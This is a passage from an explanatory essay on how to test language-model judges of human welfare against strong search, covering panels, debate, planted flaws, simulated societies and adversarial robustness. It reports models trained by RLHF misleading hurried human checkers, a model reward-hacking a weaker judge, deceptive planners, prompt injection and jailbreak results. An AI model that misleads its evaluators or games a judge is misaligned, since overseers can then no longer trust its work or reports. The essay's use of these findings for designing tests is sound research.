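|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings by ordinary people | Nonsense and open cruelty | Harm buried in a long plan, or presented persuasively |
| A panel with time and full information | Most harms that follow from the facts supplied | Facts nobody supplied, and effects that are hard to imagine |
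| Experts | Technical mistakes, such as what a drug does to old people | Errors of value, on which experts have no special authority |
| A stronger language model | Inconsistencies across thousands of plans | Errors that it shares with the judge |
| A simulated world with a fixed welfare measure | The exact size of every departure from the measure | Faults in the measure itself |

The panel is the best general choice because it can consider facts and values together, and its members' disagreements are informative. But it is slow and expensive, so testers could use it on only a few plans.

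A stronger model can read far more, but it adds less when its errors overlap with the judge's. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three language-model judges was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the leading judges made mostly the same mistakes.

In a simulated world, the testers decide what welfare is. For example, they could write a program that simulates a town, tracks each resident's health, companionship and free time, and calculates welfare from the three with a fixed formula. A planner would then search for towns that a judge rates highly, and the testers could calculate how much the judge had overrated each one. The formula would be the closest equivalent to an answer key in mathematics. But if the judge gave a town a low score because its residents were never allowed to leave, and the formula ignored that, the test would wrongly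 count the score as an error.

### When people accept more wrong answers

Quick human ratings are the easiest reference to collect, but optimization can make them worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people's judgments of models trained by reinforcement learning on stand-ins for human approval. In one task, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. The study compared their decisions with the verdict of several readers who had no time limit. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run it on tests of their own. The study compared their decisions with the results of a full set of tests.

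After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models were correct hardly more often. The next table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and training signal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

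The students who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, but its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test they wrote. The trained models also invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, later reported serious faults in this set-up. The training code cut stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482, which removed the information needed to answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model was given none of the story, so its rewards could depend on whether an argument sounded right but not on whether the story supported it. The reviewers retested one of the three settings with full stories, a newer language model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during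 training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators don't have all the information either.

The original result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, and the reviewers think the reported effects are probably much too large. It is better evidence about the people, who accepted more wrong answers when training had rewarded arguments for sounding right. The faulty set-up may also be closer than the corrected one to how futures are judged. A welfare judge that has only a plan's own description, or a person who rates the plan in three minutes, is in much the same position as a reward model that was never given the story.

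### Debate as an aid to judging

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. One might defend the care-home plan while the other quotes the line in the kitchen schedule that mentions sedatives. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. Consultants caused many of the human judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence.

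*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is a modest improvement. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, but discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

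The same study found mixed results for language-model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On panels of copies of one model, outnumbered members who were right gave up their answer more often than outnumbered members who were wrong. On panels of different models, those who were wrong gave up their answer more often. A reference panel should therefore have varied members who vote before they talk.

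A debater can also mislead human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a common bias in human reasoning, and 121 of 196 judges sided with that debater. Only 59 could identify afterwards which debater had done this.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results with model judges. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with the weaker model of each pair as the judge. Debate helped in three pairs, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as testimony to summarize. A single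 critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so a welfare judge might need only one critique from a good critic.

Some judges may do better with formats other than debate. On disputed claims about Covid and the climate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a single adviser gave model judges larger gains but also larger losses than debate did. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average when the two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

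*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, has the most relevant result for search because it trained a model against the judge. The model solved mathematics problems and a weaker model judged its solutions, with an answer key kept aside as the reference. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Training directly on the answer key gave 77.3% accuracy.

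The critic also needed a length limit. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Capping each critique at 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. A critic of care-home plans with the same habits could lead a judge to reject good plans.

All of these questions have right answers. Debate could plausibly reveal hidden sedatives, since their presence is a question of fact. It cannot establish a correct answer to whether bliss is worth more than freedom, but good debaters could at least make sure that panel members have heard the case for the theory they reject.

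### A rule for counting errors

People disagree about some extreme futures for good reasons, so testers need a rule for which of a judge's verdicts to count as errors. Under a cautious rule, a verdict is an error only if nearly all informed people reject it under each of the three theories. Testers would list contested cases separately and report both totals.

For example, a tester could take the plan that a judge scores highest and an alternative that it scores lower, such as the care home as it is now. Twenty panel members read both, along with all the relevant facts. They then vote privately on which is better for the residents, once assuming that only pleasure matters, once assuming that only satisfied preferences matter, and once assuming that objective goods matter. If at least 18 prefer the alternative in each vote, the judge has made an error.

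Under this rule, a judge makes an error if it approves of drugging residents into a dull calm, while an experience machine that people chose for themselves is a contested case. The galaxy of blissful AIs can't be classified as either until the judge's users say whether AIs' welfare counts.

The result also depends on who sits on the panel. AI Frontiers quotes estimates by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. If 15% of eligible panelists would accept a future without humans, a random panel of 20 would fall short of 18 rejections about 60% of the time. The same future could then be classed as an error by a panel drawn from the public and as contested by one drawn from the AI industry. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues argue in *Positive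 Alignment* (2026) that what makes a good life varies with culture and circumstances, and that people and communities should keep the power to decide what an AI system pursues on their behalf. On that view, a panel on care homes should include residents.

A critic could object that the rule counts only blatant failures, while a strong search is likely to produce subtle ones. Both the panel and the judge can mistake a plan with a hidden harm for an excellent one. If each member independently overlooks a certain harm 10% of the time, the chance that at least 18 of 20 notice it is 68% for one theory. For all three theories, the chance is between 31% and 68%, depending on how much the same members overlook it under each. If members overlook it half the time, which is roughly how Wen and colleagues' hurried checkers performed, the chance for one theory is about one in 5,000.

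The objection is right that the number of errors found is only a minimum. A low count from hurried readers is worth almost nothing. Testers can estimate how much a panel misses by slipping in plans whose faults they already know, but they may underestimate it if planted faults are easier to spot. One detection method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs. When Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, whose misleading answers nobody had planted, it did little better than chance.

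The contested list partly makes up for what the strict count misses. Suppose a judge slightly overvalues comfort compared with freedom. Each of its highest-rated plans might be defensible, so the panel would record no errors. But if 5 of 100 random plans are contested, compared with 60 of the 100 highest-scoring ones, and hedonists would favour nearly all of those 60, then the judge is biased toward hedonism and the search is amplifying that bias. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against this kind of hidden assumption about the good life in systems meant to help people flourish.

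A looser rule could count a plan as bad whenever most of the panel dislikes it. It would catch more bad plans, but it would also penalize a judge for disagreeing with a majority that might be wrong, as majorities have been about slavery. The strict rule is better for deciding whether a judge is broken. A city choosing a plan for real residents should be more careful and has good reason to turn down anything on the contested list.

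## How could welfare judgments be tested against search and strong planners?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that searches for futures a language model rates as good for people and then checks the highest-rated ones against human judgments. The Center for AI Safety ran a search of this kind, but for what models prefer for themselves. Other projects have shown models strange or hopeful futures without searching for the ones that score best.

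The blogger dynomight wrote twelve moral puzzles, eight of them set in the year 2825. In one, aliens offer to merge all human souls into a single perfect being. In another, an AI could try to persuade humanity to be eaten by a giant squid that feels everything 10 trillion times more deeply than people do. Eight leading models and 1,547 readers guessed what percentage of Western adults would approve. The models' guesses were fairly close to the readers', and the answers became more scattered as the puzzles got stranger. This is decent evidence that models can predict what people think of odd futures. But a person made up the puzzles, and predicting approval differs from judging what is good for somebody.

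In an informal online challenge from ChatGPT's early days, people searched by hand for a future that more than 80% of people would call bad for humanity but ChatGPT would call good. An entry earned full marks only if ChatGPT clearly understood the future and its consequences, low marks if ChatGPT missed an obvious consequence, and none if the entry relied on a jailbreak. When one participant proposed that every human be maximally happy at all times, ChatGPT listed complications such as a loss of purpose. Another got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to equivocate about an AI that had eliminated humanity and was simulating improved people who could not suffer.

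*UtopiaBench* ranks written visions of the future by how good, specific and plausible they are, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores new entries automatically. At launch the top entry was *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the company that makes Claude. The site's creator doesn't think it is a great vision of utopia. *Detailed Ideal World Benchmark*, a proposal without results, would have a model describe its ideal world in detail while being given good and bad moral arguments in the same framing. People would then judge the result, perhaps by stating what probability of human extinction they would prefer to that world.

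### Five designs

The following designs for testing welfare judges adapt methods developed for other judges or purposes. None of these designs is a published protocol.

| Design | What testers vary | What they measure | Failure it can detect | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n over generated futures | Number of candidates | Judge's and panel's scores for the winners | Overrated futures that are rare among ordinary drafts | Features that sway judge and panel alike |
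| Writer that revises a future | Rounds of revision; whether facts may change | Rise in the judge's score; panel's score for the final version | Weakness for certain wording; overrated futures that sampling rarely reaches | A weak writer; lost facts that nobody notices |
| Planted flaws | One important detail | Fall in the judge's score compared with the panel's | A known harm that the judge ignores or underweights | Alarming words that give the flaw away |
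| Planner in a simulated society | Number of policies tried; what the judge sees | Judge's score against recorded welfare | Overrated policies, including ones whose harm appears late | Faults in the simulation or its measure of welfare |
| Search inside the model's representations | Distance moved along an internal direction | Panel's score for the resulting text | Extremes that a search using written scores would take too long to reach | A direction that tracks cheerfulness instead of welfare |

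### Best-of-n over generated futures

The simplest design follows the procedure Gao, Schulman and Hilton used on reward models, but replaces their gold model with a panel of people. Suppose a research team tests a judge that a city wants to use for planning. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The team writes 200 starting futures. Each describes a town, school or care home as it will be in ten years if nothing changes.
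2. For each one, a writer model produces 10,000 candidate futures that the same place could reach on its budget.
3. The judge scores every candidate from −10 (much worse for the people there than the starting future) to 10 (much better). This takes two million scorings.
4. For each starting future, the team keeps the highest scorer among the first 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates.
5. Five panel members rate each winner on the same scale. They see the starting future beside it, but not the judge's score or the number of candidates it beat.

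The smaller pools are part of the larger ones, so the same future sometimes wins at more than one budget. For example, the best of 100 has a one-in-ten chance of being among the first 10. The panel therefore reads about 920 different futures instead of 1,000. At 20 minutes per future, its members together spend about 1,500 hours reading, which limits the experiment more than computing does.

The team also has to give all the futures a similar length and layout before the panel reads them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that an increase of one standard deviation in the length of chatbot answers was associated with 5.56 more points in people's ratings, and a similar increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. If the judge also favours long texts, a search will select them, and the panel may overrate them for the same reason. The panel's score would then keep rising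 after the futures had stopped improving.

The invented results are as follows.

| Candidates per starting future | Judge's average | Panel's average | Winners the panel rated −3 or lower, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 52 |

The team plots one point for each budget, with the judge's average on the horizontal axis and the panel's on the vertical. If the two always agreed, the points would lie on a diagonal line. The first three points fall increasingly below it, with the panel's average rising by about 0.6 for each 1.0 rise in the judge's. The optimizer's curse alone would produce a gap like this, so it isn't a sign of any special flaw in the judge. From 100 to 1,000 candidates, the panel's average barely changes. After that, the judge's average rises by 1.3 while the panel's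 falls by 2.1.

The peak in the table is at 1,000 candidates, but the true peak could be elsewhere. Suppose the margin of error is 0.4 for the change from 100 to 1,000 candidates and 0.7 for the change from 1,000 to 10,000. The rise of 0.2 could be due to chance, but the fall of 2.1 could not. If the curve rises once and falls once, the team can say only that it peaks somewhere between 10 and 10,000 candidates. To narrow this down, the panel can read the winners among the first 300 and the first 3,000. The judge has already scored those candidates, so the panel only has to do more reading.

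A second plot, with one point for each of the 200 winners from the largest pools, shows two clusters that explain the fall. In one, 148 winners average 7.4 from the judge and 4.8 from the panel, so in most places the extra search still found better futures. In the other, 52 winners average 9.3 from the judge and −6 from the panel. A single type of flaw that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 candidates would produce roughly the counts of 1, 6 and 52. A panel that read 1,000 random candidates would have had a 97% chance of missing that flaw.

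The average can also hide serious harms. It is highest at 1,000 candidates, but 6 of the 200 winners at that size are seriously harmful, compared with 1 of 200 at 100 candidates. A city that can't easily reverse its decisions would do better to stop at 100 candidates.

When the judge and the panel disagree, the judge may be right. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compared models' judgments of 121 games with people's judgments and with the answers from game theory. GPT-5's judgments were closer to game theory than those of OpenAI's o3, but further from people's. No comparable theory exists for judging possible futures, so the panel should hear the best case for the judge's verdict before finalizing its ratings, and the team should list contested futures separately.

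### Was the description false or the valuation wrong?

The 52 harmful winners could have got their high scores in several ways, which need different fixes. To find out which of these happened, the team has the judge score two new versions of each winner. The first is a plain rewrite by someone else that keeps the facts but none of the original phrasing. The second adds a full, human-checked list of consequences, covering what residents eat and drink, who makes decisions for them, what happens to those who refuse, and who loses out.

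| What happens to the score | Likely cause | Harmful winners (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| It collapses after the plain rewrite | Wording that influenced the judge | 12 |
| It collapses only when the list is added | Facts that the text left out or the judge overlooked | 24 |
| It stays high | A wrong valuation | 16 |

The team should add lists of consequences to some of the sound winners too, because a long list may lower any score. If the sound winners lose half a point on average, the same loss in a harmful one doesn't show that the judge responded to the harm. The judge should also score the original text a second time. If a score of 9.3 falls to 6, part of the first score was random noise.

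A full list can make the judge's task too easy. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) asks whether pointing out the relevant features of moral test cases in advance changes how competent models appear. A line saying that residents receive sedatives without their knowledge points out such a feature. The team could therefore use two lists, a short one with the sedation at the top and a long one with it as item 41 of 60. A judge that objects only when it reads the short list has acceptable values but overlooks the sedation in the long one. It would still approve bad plans in practice, because nobody would write the short list for it.

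A judge may also know everything in the plan but forecast its results badly. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests forecasts with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a proposal passes or does not pass. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Its 60 scenarios have no stated base rate, and reasonable estimates range from 20% to 80%, so a model has to use judgment. For a care home, the team might ask how likely it is that most residents can still leave freely after five years, and then how likely it is that most cannot. Answers of 85% and 40% would suggest that the judge tends to agree with whatever the question proposes. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so the team should also tell the judge the outcome and have it score the plan again. If the score then falls sharply, the bad forecast had raised the first score, and the judge's valuation may be sound.

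In every design, the judge may behave differently because the material looks like a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect for judgments about war. The team can check for it by presenting some of the futures as routine planning documents and others as an evaluation, then comparing the scores.

### A writer that revises against the score

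Sampling 10,000 separate drafts is a wasteful way to search, because no draft benefits from the ones before it. In *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), language-model judges guide a process in which each round of solutions builds on the best of the last. On a software task, the method met 61.9% of requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best alternative. On a task with complex instructions, the share of perfect results rose from 72% to 95%. A judge's opinions can therefore drive a long search, and in this case the search produced better work. The same loop can test a welfare judge if it begins with a bad future:

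1. The panel agrees that a future is bad for the people in it, and the team lists the 30 facts that matter most.
2. The writer model sees the judge's score and reasons, then produces eight revisions.
3. A separate model, with people checking a sample, discards any revision that is hard to read or has lost or blurred one of the 30 facts.
4. The judge scores the rest, and the best one goes into the next round.

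After 50 rounds, the judge has scored at most 400 revisions. If each round added a tenth of a point, the score would have risen by five points, probably more than the best of 400 separate drafts could gain. Since the facts haven't changed, the whole rise is error. In a second run, the writer is also allowed to change the facts, and the panel rates the final future. This run can detect a wrong valuation, because the writer can move towards whatever kind of life the judge overrates.

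The search that Pathmanathan and Huang ran against reward models balances score against readability at each word. To find bad answers with high scores, the writer picks whichever of its likely next words has the highest value of

r + α log p

where r is the reward model's score for the text so far, p is the word's ordinary probability, and α sets the importance of normal prose. With α = 1, a word that brings the score to 6 and has a probability of 0.2 gets 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. A stranger word that brings the score to 8 but has a probability of 0.001 gets 8 − 6.9 = 1.1, so the writer picks the first. Their three measures would also suit a test of welfare judges: whether the text still belongs to its original class (here, bad futures), how readable it is, and how often it gets the wrong score. They report that random changes also turned up bad answers with high scores. That kind of search is cheap,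 so a team might as well run it first.

If the writer fails to raise the score, the judge may be robust or the writer may be poor at searching. Planting a weakness helps distinguish the two. The team could secretly instruct one copy of the judge to add two points to any plan with a fountain, then run the same search against it. If fountains don't become common in the resulting futures, the search is too weak for its failure against the real judge to be good evidence of robustness.

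### Planted flaws

The designs above wait for a search to find a flaw. Testers can also write flaws into sound futures, which shows whether the judge responds to a particular harm. They write each future twice, with one difference that matters:

- Consent removed: "Those who declined the evening choir kept their evenings free" becomes "Staff brought down those who declined the evening choir."
- Preferences altered without permission: "Most residents came to love the choir" becomes "Most residents came to love the choir because of a drug that the kitchen put in their tea without telling them."

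The judge and the panel score both versions. If the drug lowers the future's score by five points with the panel and by one with the judge, the judge gives it a fifth of the weight that people do.

Small changes to a scenario's wording can expose large differences between models' and people's judgments. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models matched people's moral ratings on 30 scenarios but diverged from them when a few words were changed. For example, people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models largely rated the two the same. All four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may well do better, but the method is easy to repeat.

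Ashkinaze and colleagues, who separated a user's values from surface features, first checked that people saw the difference. Among the features they kept, people's ratings correctly distinguished values from shallow preferences about 90% of the time. Testers of a welfare judge need a similar check: the panel should confirm that each flaw makes life worse and that a harmless change of similar length does not. Testers can also borrow the study's main idea by pairing each flaw with something attractive. If every town that drugs its tea also has a better clinic, the judge has to weigh the clinic against the drugging, as it would have to weigh benefits against harms in a plan from a planner optimized for a high score.

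Search shows whether a flaw helps a possible future score well. Suppose the flaw is drugged tea, and 1% of all candidates contain it. If the tea didn't affect scores, about 1% of the top-scoring candidates would contain it too. A share near zero means the judge penalizes it. A share of 20% means that either the tea itself raises scores or the better clinic that comes with it outweighs the harm. Testers can find out which by removing the clinic.

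The main confound is vocabulary. A judge may mark down the phrase "without consent" wherever it appears and miss the same harm in milder language. Some reward models mark down the names of minorities in the same way. Testers should describe some flaws in bland administrative prose and use alarming words in harmless sentences, such as "Nobody was enrolled without consent."

Testers should also ask the judge for its reasons, because it can lower a score for the wrong reason. A judge that marks down the drugged tea because the drug is expensive, for example, would presumably accept the tea if the drug were cheap. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that three leading models gave the same moral verdict as the majority of human annotators 88–89% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The study then compared the reasons behind those verdicts, since two judges can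 agree for different reasons.

A model's judgment can also depend on the form of its answer. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested eleven models on scenarios in which a government restricts people's rights, often during an emergency. On a rating scale, none of the models differed significantly from people. In open-ended answers, nine did, and seven of the eleven endorsed the restrictions more than people had. The human baseline is weak because only four people rated 20 scenarios, but the result is still a good reason to collect written verdicts as well as ratings.

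### A planner in a simulated society

In a simulated society, testers can compare the judge's answers with recorded welfare instead of with a panel's answers. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulates a society in which language models play both the workers and a planner who sets taxes. The program records how much each worker works, how well off each one is, and how much the society gains overall. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models distribute a simulated society's resources. Even the most advanced models leaned strongly towards maximizing the total, which often led to severe inequality, and social persuasion easily changed their decisions. A model's conversational skill was a poor guide to how well it distributed resources.

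In these studies the models act as planners or residents, so a team would need to add a judge to test one. A planner proposes 1,000 policies for a town, the program runs each for ten simulated years, and the planner reports what happened. The judge scores the reports, and the team compares the top-scoring policy's score with the welfare the program recorded. The judge then scores the complete records instead. If it overrates the winning policy only when it reads the planner's report, the report was misleading. Overrating the policy in both cases would mean that the judge misread the records or misjudged the value of the outcomes.

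*Steering the Herd* (2025) shows how a planner can do harm that a report might easily leave out. The planner controls only the precision of the information that simulated agents receive before they choose. Welfare is the agents' total expected utility over time. Planners with their own agenda lowered it by 40 to 50%, even under tight constraints, by hiding the true state of the world. Every agent still chose freely, so a report on a town run this way could truthfully describe free choices and satisfied customers.

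The same study offers a way to locate errors by comparing three set-ups: a mathematically optimal planner with ideal agents, a language-model planner with language-model agents, and the optimal planner with language-model agents. When two set-ups differ in only one part, a difference in their results can be traced to that part. A team testing a judge could likewise replace the simulated residents with simpler ones that follow fixed rules. This would help if one language model plays both the residents and the judge, because residents who share the judge's opinions might report being happy with whatever the judge approves of.

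A strong planner may also exploit faults in the program. If the program doesn't make tired people ill, the planner could abolish sleep to give everyone more free time, which would raise the recorded welfare. People therefore need to read the winning policies in this design too.

### Search inside the model's representations

Testers can search directly with a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that encode text before the model writes anything. *Value Probes* (2026) uses a similar method to audit models for bad behaviour. A probe, which is a small program that reads a model's activations, estimates how promising a conversation is for an auditor trying to expose bad behaviour. The search then continues the most promising conversations.

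For a welfare judge, the steps would be:

1. Show the model several thousand pairs of futures that people have already compared, and record its activations.
2. Fit a probe that gives the preferred future in each pair the higher number.
3. Start writing ten futures, extend each in ten ways, and keep the ten of the 100 results that the probe rates highest.
4. Repeat until the futures are complete, then give them to the judge and the panel.

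A probe can take much less compute to run than a judge that writes out its reasoning, so the search can cover many more candidates. It can also rate unfinished text, so the search can use its ratings to steer the writing. If the judge rates the probe's top candidates highly and the panel does not, the team has found overrated futures that best-of-n might have needed millions of drafts to reach.

If the judge gives them low scores, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may have learned to detect cheerful prose, which goes with good futures in most of the training pairs. *Value Probes* separates the search method from the source of the estimate, so different estimates can guide the same search. A team could run the search three times, guided by the original probe, by the judge's written score, and by a probe trained only to detect a cheerful tone. If the searches guided by the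 two probes find similar futures, the original probe probably tracks tone.

Testers can search further by optimizing "soft prompts", strings of numbers that enter a model in place of words. The Center for AI Safety optimized these as well as text and images. Such a search may reach extremes that no sentence could produce, so it can show what a model's idea of a good future leads to, but not that a planner could get there. If the model judges written plans, a soft prompt is useful mainly as a lead, and testers would have to find readable text with a similar effect before counting it as an error.

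### Soares's test with old text

In the exchange with Barnett described earlier, Nate Soares proposed a test that involves no search. Developers would train a model only on data up to 1990, or remove everything written by the AI alignment community from its training data. They would then ask the model what superintelligent machines should do, meaning machines that far surpass every human intellectually, as the mathematician I. J. Good described them in 1965. To pass, the model would have to propose something like Yudkowsky's idea that the machine do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, or Paul Christiano's idea that it follow the conclusions a person would reach after long isolated thought. Soares predicted that the next generation of models would fail.

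He also warned against reading much into a pass. In his view, people arrive at these indirect proposals when they notice how hard it is to say directly what is worth optimizing for. The proposals contain very little about what that is, so he called the test only tangentially relevant to the ability in dispute. A pass would be some evidence that the model can think fairly deeply and originally about the subject. It would not show that a superintelligence could safely follow the model's own idea of human reflection, or that the model is a sound judge of welfare, since a model that came up with Yudkowsky's proposal could still give the sedated care home a 9.5.

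Nobody appears to have run the test, but models trained on old text now exist. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of text published before 1931. Its answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They also quote Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity.

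Asking a modern model to pretend it has not read about alignment is no substitute for using one that has not. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914, along with the date, and prompted it to continue them. A second model, trained to date historical prose, could still distinguish its continuations from prose of the period. If even style is hard to suppress, a modern model is unlikely to set aside everything it has read about alignment.

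In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, AI safety researcher Owain Evans explains that there may be too little training text from the period, and that later text can slip in. A scanned book with a modern introduction would be enough to contaminate the data. Later ideas can also enter after the main training. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the chat version of talkie was trained further with a language-model judge, which could have passed on modern preferences. Soares's question should therefore go to the version without that training, although it is worse at following instructions. Because the text stops before 1931, the tester would also have to explain what a superintelligent machine is, and the explanation could hint at the answer.

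A failure by talkie would mean little, since it is small by current standards and would probably fail at much easier questions. A cut-off of 1990 allows far more text, but that text includes philosophy that comes close to the answer. In 1986, Peter Railton defined a person's good in terms of what a fully informed version of that person would want them to want. A model trained on Railton's work could pass by applying his idea to machines, which is less impressive than inventing the idea.

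The tester's own search can also produce false matches. If a tester samples 10,000 answers and looks for one that resembles Yudkowsky's proposal, a vague remark about wise advisers may seem to qualify, because the tester is choosing the best of 10,000 using flawed judgment. To prevent this, the tester could fix the number of answers in advance, mix in answers from a deliberately weak model, and have people grade them all without knowing which model wrote each one.

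## What would count as evidence of robustness?

Suppose a city tests a welfare judge on 1,000 random care-home plans and a panel finds no serious mistake in its judgments. If the judge badly misjudges a share p of such plans, the chance of seeing no mistake in n plans is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of being misled by luck, so they set this chance to 0.05 and solve for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives p ≈ 3/n. With 95% confidence, then, the judge badly misjudges at most about 0.3% of plans like these. The same formula gives the earlier figure of about 30,000 cases without a serious mistake to exclude a rate of one in 10,000.

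A planner can easily find the remaining errors. If the judge really does badly misjudge 0.3% of plans, a planner that writes 1,000 plans has a 95% chance of writing at least one of these, and it will choose that plan if the mistake raises the score enough. The test therefore has to be much larger than the search. If the city wants no more than 1% of its searches to contain such a plan, a search over n candidates needs a rate below about 0.01/n, and showing that requires testing 300n plans without finding a bad misjudgment. For 10,000 candidates, that is 3 million plans, or a million hours of reading at 20 minutes each.

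Reading only the winners takes far less work. If a panel reads the winners of 300 separate searches of 10,000 candidates each and finds none badly overrated, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such searches produce a badly overrated winner. However, this result applies only to the planner and search method the team used.

A targeted search may find errors that a very large random test misses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues. They trained a network to tell which of two high-dimensional spheres a point lay on, one with a radius of 1 and the other with a radius of 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, so its error rate was probably below 3 in 10 million. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so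 it would misclassify some points on the spheres. Random sampling almost never finds these points, but a search that uses the network's output to choose each step can move directly toward them.

### The standard from adversarial machine learning

Researchers who study attacks on AI systems have learned to distrust a defence that has withstood only old attacks. A convincing test has four parts, all of which apply to welfare judges.

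The search has to be adaptive, meaning that its designers know how the judge and its defences work and look for ways around them. *AutoDojo* (2026) does this for defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Whenever developers retrain a detector on the attacks it missed, the benchmark runs the same optimization against the new detector. The strongest defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the details of each action, rather than trying to detect malicious text. A city could similarly require that medication orders come only from a doctor's list, whatever the winning plan recommends.

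Testers also have to state how many futures the search scored, how much computing it used, and whether it had access to the judge's reasons or internal activations. "No failure found" means little without this information. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) used the attacker's budget to measure robustness, counting the training steps an attacker needed to beat a game-playing agent. In a simple game of laser tag, agents trained for 25 million steps against copies of themselves lost to attackers trained, on average, for fewer than 15 million. Attackers needed more training to beat agents that had practised against a varied group of opponents. Some of the self-trained agents were much harder to exploit than others, although they differed only in their random starting points, so a city should test the exact judge it plans to use.

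Developers should hold out some of the search methods and never use them while improving the judge. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model to resist an attacking model, then tried other ways of getting it to comply with harmful requests. Two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time, down from 45.0% and 48.8% before training. A third, which adds strings of optimized tokens, still succeeded 25.3% of the time. The defence mainly targeted readable prompts, so a test with only the first two methods would have made the model look much safer than it was.

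Finally, the testers have to show that their search can find known flaws, such as the planted preference for fountains described among the test designs.

Published defences have a poor record against such tests. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a cycle in research on image classifiers. Training on simple one-step attacks stopped those attacks, so researchers developed multi-step ones. Others answered with a new training method called defensive distillation, which attackers also defeated. Each defence targeted particular attacks and usually gave little protection against others.

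### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Go is a useful test case because computers play it far better than people, so a lack of general skill can't explain their failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

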